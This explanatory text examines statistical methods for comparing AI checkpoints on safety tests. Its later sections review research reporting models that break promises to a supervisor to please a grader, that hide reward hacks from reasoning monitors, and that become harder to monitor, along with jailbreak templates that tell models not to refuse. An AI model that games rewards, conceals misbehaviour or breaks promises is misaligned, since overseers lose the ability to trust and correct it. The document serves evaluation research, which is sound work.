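A common mistake is to treat the 4,000 outputs as independent. That gives a standard error of 0.47 points, less than half the correct figure. The evaluator would need to send 4,000 different prompts once each to get a standard error that small, so adding a new prompt reduces the standard error more than sampling an existing prompt again. New prompts are often harder to get, though, because someone has to write and check them.

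*W* depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator chooses. For a single prompt with violation rate *p*, it is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Taking 40 outputs per prompt, as Wang and colleagues did, therefore makes most sense for prompts with violation rates near 50%, like theirs.

Running the same test several times and reporting the spread measures only the second term of the formula. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) ran each of its reasoning tests eight times, found a standard deviation below 0.5% on most of them, and concluded that its results were statistically reliable. They may be, but the spread doesn't establish that, because all eight runs used the same questions. In the example above, repeated runs with one output per prompt would vary by about 0.9 points, although the full standard error is 1.5 points.

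Lowering the temperature also makes the runs agree without making the score more informative. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. At a temperature of zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so *W* falls to zero but *B* rises to 1/4. The total for one output per question is still 1/4, and extra samples can no longer reduce it.

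### Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts

If the evaluator tests two checkpoints on separate sets of 400 prompts, with one output per prompt, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.1 points, because the errors in both scores add up. It is better to use the same prompts for both in a *paired comparison*, where the evaluator subtracts one checkpoint's result from the other's on each prompt and then averages the differences. A prompt that is difficult for both checkpoints raises both rates, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

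If the two checkpoints have equal variances and their per-prompt violation rates have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(V_1 - V_0) = \frac{2B(1-r)}{n} + \frac{2W}{nk}$$

With *r* = 0.9, the between-prompt part falls from 0.12 to 0.012, while the within-prompt part stays at 0.06.

| Standard error | One output per prompt | Ten outputs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint's score | 1.5 points | 1.25 points |
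| Difference, separate prompts | 2.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Difference, same prompts | 1.34 points | 0.67 points |

Extra samples per prompt reduce the error much more in the paired comparison. Pairing cancels most of the variation between prompts but not the sampling noise, because the evaluator samples each checkpoint's outputs separately. Sampling noise therefore makes up most of the remaining error, and sampling ten outputs per prompt halves the total error.

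Chang and colleagues give some idea of realistic correlations. Per-prompt non-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models that started from the same pretrained model and had the same safety training, with only the order of the examples changed. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning share a pretraining run but differ by more than the order of examples, so the evaluator has to estimate *r* from the evaluation results.

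The same pattern appears in tests of capability. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that sampling noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions once the comparison is paired. One example compares two training runs from the same checkpoint on 500 programming tasks. With one output per task, their difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised it to 3.5. Safety tests may benefit less from extra samples, because many models give the same label to most prompts nearly every time, as Larsen's flip rates showed.

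Miller also gives a formula for planning the size of a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[2B(1-r) + 2W/k\right]}{\delta^2}$$

prompts. For a change of 2 points in the example, this comes to about 1,410 prompts with one output each or 350 with ten.

Readers can't calculate the standard error of the paired difference from two separately published scores. Miller recommends publishing the difference with its standard error and confidence interval, along with the correlation between the two models' scores.

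### Prompts that resemble each other

All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Safety tests often break this assumption by putting one harmful request into many jailbreak templates or translating it into several languages. If the model refuses the request in one template, it will probably refuse it in another, so ten versions of one request provide less information than ten separate requests would.

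The remedy is a *clustered* standard error. It adds up the deviations from the average within each group of related prompts before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. If every group has *m* prompts and results within a group have a correlation of *c*, clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + (*m* − 1)*c*. Suppose the 400 prompts are 40 requests, each written in ten templates, and *c* = 0.3. The variance is then 3.7 times as large, and the standard error rises from 1.5 points to 2.9.

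Miller found an effect of this size in real data from a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. In a paired comparison, the evaluator applies the same clustering method to the differences between the two models' scores on each question.

In some safety tests, each prompt belongs to two kinds of groups at once. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts from HarmBench that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates. Grouping them by request alone ignores the similarity between prompts that share a template, so the evaluator should account for both groupings.

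### When violations are rare or absent

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many tests are too small for this approximation. They simulated tests with known true scores and counted how often the interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, a "95%" interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Clustered intervals also failed when there was little data.

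The problem can be much worse in safety evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true scores uniformly between 0 and 1, whereas a good model's violation rate is close to zero. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of finding no violations. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the test has proved the model perfectly safe.

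Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

$$\frac{V + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. The table compares the two for 400 prompts with one output each.

| Violations | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.95% |
| 4 | 0.02% to 1.98% | 0.39% to 2.54% |
| 40 | 7.1% to 12.9% | 7.4% to 13.3% |

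The two nearly agree at 40 violations, so the number of violations matters as well as the number of prompts. Their other recommendation is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every violation rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. After *S* violations in *n* prompts, this gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *n* − *S*. For zero violations in 400 prompts, the interval's upper end is about 0.9%. The Bayesian approach also extends to related prompts by giving each group its own violation rate.

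If a model produces no violations in *n* samples, the true rate is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a quick approximation called the rule of three. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) applies it to a model that never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, which puts the true rate below 0.3%.

Here *n* has to be the number of prompts. An evaluator who finds no violations in ten outputs for each of 400 prompts should divide 3 by 400 and report an upper limit of 0.75%, rather than divide by 4,000 and report 0.075%. Suppose the model always helps with one in every 200 harmful requests that people might make, and always refuses the rest. A test of 400 prompts has a 13% chance of including none of the requests it helps with, no matter how many times the evaluator repeats each prompt.

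The exact McNemar test works well for comparing two checkpoints with few violations. It uses only the prompts whose label changed. If training made no difference, each change is equally likely to go either way. Suppose four prompts change from safe to harmful and none change from harmful to safe. The chance of all four changes going the same way would be 12.5% if training made no difference, so this is weak evidence that it did. For six changes, the chance would be about 3%.

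These intervals cover only sampling error. If the token cap cut off some outputs, the evaluator has to widen the intervals using the bounds for unfinished outputs.

### Variation between training runs

A claim that reinforcement learning for capability makes a model less safe is about the training method, so its uncertainty also includes variation between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this variation for further training on harmless instructions. They trained two small models on two datasets, with five training seeds for each combination, and sent each checkpoint 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Sampling probably added to this gap. Still, training made the models more harmful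 on average in every setting, so the direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on three safety recipes, with two seeds for each. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers and 8.0 points in over-refusal on one test set. Two seeds give only a crude estimate of this variation, but evaluators may need more training runs to draw conclusions about over-refusal than about unsafe answers.

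Chang and colleagues have the most thorough data. They took 1-billion-parameter models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets and gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, producing 150 models. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety training seed for 19%. When they compared two datasets using one model from each, the ranking disagreed with the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

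When a single model's score was used to estimate its dataset's average, the standard error was 3.44 points. Together with the shares of variance, this suggests that the seed of the later training alone moved the score by about 2 points. The calculation is rough, and these models were trained without reinforcement learning, but it gives a plausible value for the worked example.

If each training run shifts the violation rate at random with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the evaluator compares two training methods with one run each, the standard error of the difference is

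$$\sqrt{0.67^2 + 2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

More prompts and samples can barely help, because the training runs alone contribute 2.8 points. If the evaluator compares one starting checkpoint with one that came from it, only the later one carries this variation, and the standard error is 2.1. The rise from 10% to 12% therefore supports some claims better than others:

| Claim | Standard error | 95% interval for the change |
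|---|---|---|
| This later checkpoint is less safe than the earlier one | 0.67 points | +0.7 to +3.3 points |
| This training method makes this starting checkpoint less safe | 2.1 points | −2.1 to +6.1 points |
| One training method gives less safe checkpoints than another | 2.9 points | −3.7 to +7.7 points |

One training run is enough to support the first claim, which is all a company needs when deciding whether to release the later checkpoint. A researcher needs the second claim to warn others about the training method.

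The last two intervals treat the 2 points as known, but a single run gives no information about run-to-run variation, and a few runs give little. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. The experiment invalidated five conclusions about training data and recipes that they had already written down. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

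In the low-scoring run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. So changing the seed can change how often a model gives a usable answer, and some of the variation in scores between runs may come from missing answers.

Capability scores varied less between training seeds in most other measurements. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents trained a small model, most standard deviations over three training seeds were between 1 and 3 points, although one reached 6.9.

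Fixing the training seed doesn't remove this variation. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting weights, seed and data order. After safety training, the per-prompt results of models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models that shared one pretraining run. The same rounding differences that make greedy decoding unrepeatable seem enough to produce what is effectively a new run.

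Researchers who can't repeat training can at least report what they measured instead. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety training method, sampled outputs from one trained model five times and states that this does not replace training with several seeds. *SafeEvo* (2026) compared safety training on a selected part of a network with training on random parts of the same size, using four training seeds per condition to check whether the difference held across training runs. To check whether it also held across prompts, the paper recalculated the difference on many random redraws of its 159 prompts, a method called the bootstrap. On one model, every run that trained the selected part had a lower attack success rate than all 18 runs that trained random parts.

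### Many tests at once

SORRY-Bench sorts its harmful requests into 44 categories. An evaluator who tests for a change in each category at the 5% level should expect about two false positives even if training changed nothing, and may then explain them as effects of training.

Without a correction, 21 independent tests would have a 66% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Holm's correction limits that chance to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 21 tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/21, or about 0.0024, the next below 0.05/20, and so on, and the evaluator stops at the first that misses its threshold. The correction works only if the evaluator counts every test, including those left out of the paper.

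### Showing that nothing changed

Developers often want to say that training did *not* affect safety, but a result of "no significant difference" can't establish that. A test with ten prompts would rarely find a significant difference, even if training had made the model much less safe.

In an *equivalence test*, the evaluator presumes a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest acceptable change in either direction, and claims equivalence only if the 90% interval for the change lies entirely inside that margin. The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.

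Suppose the margin is 3 points and the measured rise is 1 point. With one output per prompt in the paired example, the 90% interval runs from −1.2 to +3.2 points. The rise isn't significant, but the evaluator can't claim equivalence either. With ten outputs per prompt, the interval runs from −0.1 to +2.1 points, and the evaluator can claim equivalence for these two checkpoints. For two training methods with one run each, the interval is almost 10 points wide, so it can't fit inside the margin whatever the measured difference.

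If only a rise in harm matters, the evaluator can test for *non-inferiority*, which requires only the upper end of the interval to be below the margin.

### A well-designed comparison

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) uses most of these methods in one study of mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. Running fewer experts makes a model faster, and the study examined whether it also makes the model refuse less. The paper calls running fewer experts "truncation", which is unrelated to outputs hitting a token cap. Its remedy, also called SafeStart, runs all the experts on the prompt and the first eight generated tokens.

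One study tested each model on the same 472 harmful requests, both with all its experts and with about two thirds of them. Each request came in three versions, one plain and two inside jailbreak templates. The study analysed the three versions separately, so versions of the same request never counted as independent evidence. It ran a McNemar test for each of the seven models on each version and applied Holm's correction to the 21 tests. The equivalence margin was 3 points in either direction.

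Running fewer experts had the largest effect on Qwen1.5-MoE under a template that tells the model not to refuse, raising the share of harmful responses from 46.6% to 65.0%. It turned 101 responses from safe to harmful, which implies that 14 changed from harmful to safe.

The researchers also measured how much the results vary when the model stays the same. They ran each unmodified model four more times with greedy decoding and the prompts in a different order. Across 84 such comparisons, up to 12.5% of the labels changed, and the violation rate moved by as much as 2.75 points. Four of the 84 tests were significant at the 5% level, close to the 4.2 expected by chance. The test therefore seems reliable, but a reader should be sceptical of a 2-point difference between two checkpoints that each had a single greedy run.

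An unchanged average can also hide changes on individual prompts. On plain requests to Qwen1.5-MoE, running fewer experts had zero net effect, yet 28 labels changed, compared with 9 in a rerun of the original model.

The final check used 889 new requests, with the analysis written down before any responses were generated. SafeStart was non-inferior to the original model on two of the three models tested. On the third, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the 2.6-point rise was within the non-inferiority margin, but its interval extended beyond it.

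One weakness of the study is that the researchers chose the equivalence margin after two of the models had already run, though they disclose this. The margin of 3 percentage points is also too generous for the safest models. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful responses to 1.7% of plain requests, so its rate could more than double and still count as equivalent.

The measured effect also depends on the judge. When DeepSeek-V2-Lite ran fewer experts, the judge's scores showed a significant rise of 6.6 points, while human annotators who counted only clearly harmful responses found a non-significant rise of 2.5 points. For another model, Ling-lite, between 32% and 38% of responses reached the 512-token cap, so the uncertainty from unfinished answers could be far larger than any of the published intervals.

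## How published comparisons of checkpoints handle these settings

Some published comparisons use checkpoints from a single training run, while others use models that have little in common beyond their developer. The less closely related the models are, the more factors besides the token cap and other settings could explain a difference in their scores.

### Four checkpoints from one run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares four checkpoints, from early to late, in a capability-focused reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3. The run included no safety training, so the comparison avoids the mix of capability and safety training that complicates comparisons involving DeepSeek's R1.

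They measured *reward-seeking*, meaning how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores outputs during training. A reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. These stated, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that swapped the preferences. The more each copy writes in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the more reward-seeking the checkpoint is. The researchers chose matters of style because neither option is correct. They put the preferences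 in training documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognize a test.

Both copies of a checkpoint get equal amounts of fine-tuning and are tested the same way, so anything that affects their results equally doesn't change the gap between them. Inference settings could still change the gap if they affect one copy more than the other.

One experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a particular tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

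| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 outputs. If those outputs are independent, the 62-point growth in the gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so sampling noise can't explain it. Each rate also comes from only one fine-tuned copy. To check how much copies vary, Højmark and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning five times for one style setting on GPT-OSS-20B, and the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. They call this spread a lower bound because the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, but even a spread several times as large would be small next to 62 points.

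The style results are less uniform. Højmark and colleagues measured these gaps in log-odds,

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of a style in the two copies, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% can't move much further. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour almost certainly grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. On the test with ethical dilemmas, however, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17%. The published 95% intervals cover random variation in the outputs but not the choice of tests, so they say little about what a fifteenth test would show.

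#### Whether longer reasoning explains the growth

The paper's main text doesn't give a token cap, an effort setting or a temperature. But Højmark and colleagues considered that the late checkpoint might reason for longer and so have more chances to recall the documents. They sorted the outputs from ten of the tests into five groups by the number of reasoning tokens, then recalculated the gaps within each group. At similar lengths, the late checkpoint still favoured the grader more than the early one did.

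This is good evidence against the simplest explanation based on length, but it isn't as strong as an experiment that sets the length. The check pools the ten tests, so for the early checkpoint the longest group might contain mostly the hardest tests, while for the late one it might contain a more ordinary mixture. The check is also limited to coding style and doesn't cover the broken promises.

Recall may be a bigger problem than length. In the group with the longest reasoning, the late checkpoint mentioned the preferences from the documents in about 11% of its traces and the early one in about 1%. When Højmark and colleagues kept only outputs that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew, but the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on each of the ten tests. The pairings without the grader are more convincing, because the gaps between users, leadership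 and European law changed comparatively little. We would expect those gaps to grow as well if the late checkpoint had only become better at recalling and applying the documents.

The researchers dropped outputs without a valid solution, such as refusals, and outputs with garbled text, which appeared when the fine-tuned model failed to stop. They don't report in the main text how many they dropped from each checkpoint. They repeated the analysis with the garbled outputs that contained code, and the trend was the same.

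The evidence therefore gives good support to the claim that the late checkpoint's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader much more than the early one's does. The wider claim that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking rests on a single run, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. The most useful addition would be to repeat the promise test with the late checkpoint held to the early one's reasoning length. If the gap shrank, longer reasoning would be part of how training had its effect, and the effect would still count.

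### Comparisons of what the reasoning reveals

Developers also read reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour, so some comparisons measure *chain-of-thought monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect measures of it: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows, called *controllability*. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can each increase controllability. It calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

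The interpretation of this increase in controllability depends on whether reinforcement learning changed the length of the reasoning traces. OpenAI found in March 2026 that controllability falls quickly as models reason for longer. If training lengthened the traces, its effect at a fixed length would be larger than the measured increase, because the extra length would have lowered controllability. If training shortened them, some of the increase could come from the shorter reasoning. Measuring each checkpoint's controllability at several reasoning lengths would be most informative.

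The March research also found that controllability falls as post-training increases, which seems to conflict with the later finding about reinforcement learning. The two could be compatible, because the later finding is only that reinforcement learning *can* increase controllability. A difference in how training changed reasoning length might explain some of the disagreement, but that is a guess.

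OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. A checkpoint that learned to reason more briefly could therefore get a lower monitorability score without having learned to hide anything.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) includes a simple check of whether reasoning length explains the changes in monitorability. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, and the researchers compared four loops with eight. Reasoning stayed about equally long on most tasks, which is good evidence that length didn't cause the changes. They also found no significant correlation between changes in length and changes in monitorability across 32 combinations of task, model and test. This is weaker evidence because a correlation across 32 data points has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, and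 the measured values of 0.25 and 0.17 are compatible with a modest effect.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three models before and after supervised training, reinforcement learning and a form of distillation. Three monitors read the traces, so the results don't depend on a single judge. All the training used the same seed, and a second one would be the most useful addition. The supervised training went through its data four times, while the other two methods went through theirs only once because they need more computation. The study can show how each trained checkpoint differs from its starting point, but a ranking of the three methods would partly reflect how long each one trained.

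### Why related models can't isolate reinforcement learning

Researchers often compare a reasoning model with a related model that answers directly. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous manuscript marked as under review for the conference COLM, covers 18 models, including five such pairs. In each of three runs, the researchers gave every model 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 harmless but sensitive prompts from OR-Bench, at a temperature of 0. Each model's score is its refusal rate on the harmful prompts minus its refusal rate on the harmless ones. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0.

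This score is meant to give no credit for indiscriminate refusal. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of the harmful prompts but also 49% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4.1 Mini refused 90% and 7%, respectively.

| Reasoning model and relative | Reasoning model's score | Relative's score | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V3 | 0.71 | 0.54 | +0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) |
| QwQ 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |
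| o4-mini, GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.30) |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking, Instruct | 0.43 | 0.65 | −0.22 (−0.30 to −0.14) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) |

These are bootstrap intervals over the prompts. They support the claim that these particular models scored differently under these settings, but they can't show why.

Besides whether they reason, the models in a pair can differ in pretraining, size, safety training and release date, any of which could explain a difference in their results. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash is a later generation than 2.0 Flash, and Qwen 2.5 72B has more than twice as many parameters as QwQ 32B. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, even repeating pretraining on the same data changed how often models failed to refuse. Comparing models from different training runs therefore can't isolate the effect of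 reinforcement learning, however carefully the evaluator matches the settings. Adding prompts would only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of all these differences.

The manuscript calls the Qwen3 pair its best-controlled comparison because the two share a base model with a switch for reasoning. But Qwen has also released Thinking and Instruct models that it trained separately from a shared base, and the names in the manuscript suggest that the pair is of this kind. If so, the difference between the two models includes every effect of their separate later training.

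#### Two attempts to find the cause

The researchers also told seven reasoning models to answer without step-by-step reasoning. Only two did so, including o4-mini, whose score fell by 0.23. This suggests that reasoning improves o4-mini's judgement, although the comparison with GPT-4.1 Mini seems to show that reasoning makes it worse. Both results could be right if something other than reasoning explains the difference between the two models.

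However, the instruction itself seems to have affected the scores. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini kept reasoning despite it, and their scores still fell by 0.31 and 0.28. Part of the drop for o4-mini may therefore come from the instruction.

In the second attempt, the researchers compared R1 with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning. The distilled model refused 65% of the harmful prompts and R1 refused 85%, while each refused 8% of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that R1's advantage requires reinforcement learning.

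That conclusion is too strong. R1 has 671 billion parameters and the distilled model has 32 billion, and they started from different base models. The researchers acknowledge the difference in size and point out that V3 is as large as R1 but scores no better than the distilled model. However, V3's training also differs. The researchers also suspect that R1's advantage comes from the stage that rewarded harmlessness. If they are right, the result reflects reinforcement learning for safety, and capability training could have the opposite effect.

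#### What the cap and the temperature could have done

The reasoning models had a cap of 4,000 tokens and the others a cap of 500. The researchers raised the cap to make room for the reasoning, but they don't report how many outputs reached it or how they scored those outputs.

The earlier formula for truncation shows how missing answers affect this score. If both sets of prompts have the same truncation rate *t*, the judge labels a share *s* of the truncated outputs as refusals, and $R_h$ and $R_o$ are the refusal rates among finished outputs for harmful and harmless prompts, the measured score is

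$$\big[(1-t)R_h + ts\big] - \big[(1-t)R_o + ts\big] = (1-t)(R_h - R_o)$$

Truncation therefore moves the score towards zero, whichever label the judge prefers.

Qwen3 Instruct refused 95% of harmful prompts and 31% of harmless ones. If the Thinking model behaved identically but lost 34% of its outputs to the cap, and the judge labelled about three quarters of those as refusals, it would appear to refuse 89% and 46%, which are the rates in the manuscript. Truncation could therefore matter a great deal, but the calculation doesn't show that it caused the difference, because the two assumed numbers were chosen to fit the two measured ones. There is also some evidence against it, since the Thinking model scored 0.92 on a separate set of 50 prompts, where few answers can have been missing. The evaluator could probably have measured truncation with almost no extra work by saving the stop reasons.

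DeepSeek R1 is the only reasoning model in the five pairs with a clear advantage, and that advantage may depend on the temperature. When the researchers retested R1 at a temperature of 0.7 on 50 prompts of each kind, it refused 28% of the harmless prompts instead of 14%, and its score fell from 0.71 to 0.60. They didn't retest V3, but if its score stayed at 0.54, R1's lead would shrink from 0.17 to 0.06. The retest is small, so the drop could be partly chance, but DeepSeek advises against greedy decoding for R1.

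These problems don't undermine the manuscript's point that a ranking based only on harmful prompts can differ greatly from one that also counts refusals of harmless prompts. Its explanation of why some reasoning models do better is much less well supported. Truncation rates for each model and prompt set would be the most useful addition, because they would show which of the published differences are safe to interpret.

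### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open-weight models. Their main finding, which resembles the pair comparisons, is that the three safest models all reason. They take this as evidence that reasoning makes models safer. But the three models come from two developers, OpenAI and Alibaba, which may have done more safety training than others.

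In a better test from the same study, the researchers used models that let users switch reasoning on and off, so they could compare the two modes without changing the weights. They used the developers' suggested sampling settings because these usually perform well and most people use them. They took a majority vote over nine judgements of each output to reduce noise from the judge.

Their scoring rule makes the comparison difficult, though. An output counts as unsafe if either its reasoning trace or its answer is unsafe. With reasoning off, there is no trace to fail. Fortunately, they also published separate rates for the answers on SORRY-Bench:

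| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, answer only | Reasoning on, trace or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Switching reasoning on raises the average attack success rate by 7.0 percentage points under the study's rule, but by only 1.5 points if we count just the answers. The other 5.5 points come from outputs with an unsafe trace and a safe answer. For Qwen3-32B, the rate roughly triples under the study's rule but less than doubles for answers alone.

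The stricter rule is appropriate when users can read the trace, because they can use any harmful detail in it. If the product hides the trace, the answers matter more. An evaluator comparing two checkpoints that reason for different lengths should report results under both rules, since a longer trace gives the judge more text in which to find something unsafe.

All three Qwen models became more compliant when reasoning was on, even in the rates for answers, as Ri and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B. GLM-4.5-Air became less compliant. The claim that the effect of reasoning depends on the model therefore still holds, but the ranking doesn't show that reasoning protects models in general.

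The most useful additional measurement here would be the over-refusal rate in each mode. Without it, we can't tell whether GLM-4.5-Air became better at recognizing harmful requests or just refused more of everything. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* makes the same criticism of the study's reliance on attack success rates.

Li, Zhen and colleagues also compared models with versions trained further on R1's reasoning traces. Because one model in each pair was trained from the other, this comparison avoids many of the problems of comparing less closely related models. The largest reported change was for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose attack success rate rose from 7.9% to 58.6% on one set of harmful prompts with added text that encouraged the model to comply. The scoring rule may have contributed to this rise, because only the further-trained version writes a trace. Separate rates for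 the answers would show how much. The further training imitated another model's outputs, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have done.

### Developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests, usually published with the model. The reasoning mode used in those tests matters because readers often compare a card's scores with those of earlier models.

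Anthropic pools results with reasoning on and off for models that have both modes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an older model gives harmful answers 3% of the time with reasoning off and 1% of the time with it on. With equally many outputs from each mode, its pooled rate is 2%. If a newer model that always reasons scores 1%, the rate of harmful answers appears to have halved, although the two models do equally well when both reason. The pooled comparison may still describe what users get, if they used the older model's two modes equally often. Readers need separate rows for the two modes to tell whether behaviour changed in a given mode.

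*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning is less monitorable than that of earlier models. In these tests, "less monitorable" means that the reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. This is a loss for a developer that relies on reading the traces, whatever the cause. A model that reasons more briefly would also leave less evidence, so the result doesn't show that Astra is more inclined to conceal things. Comparing Astra with an earlier model at similar reasoning lengths would help most to separate these explanations.

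Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), compares the start and end of a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analysed the run to find out what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's visible reasoning. It looked for *reward hacks*, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grading. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning.

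Google also did a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning during training. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This makes the conclusion much more convincing, because if all training tended to make models mention hacking less, the decline should have appeared in both runs.

With one training run of each kind, some of the difference could be variation between runs. It would also help to know how the length of the reasoning changed in each run. If pressure on the visible reasoning made the model write much less overall, it might have mentioned fewer hacks without learning to omit them specifically.
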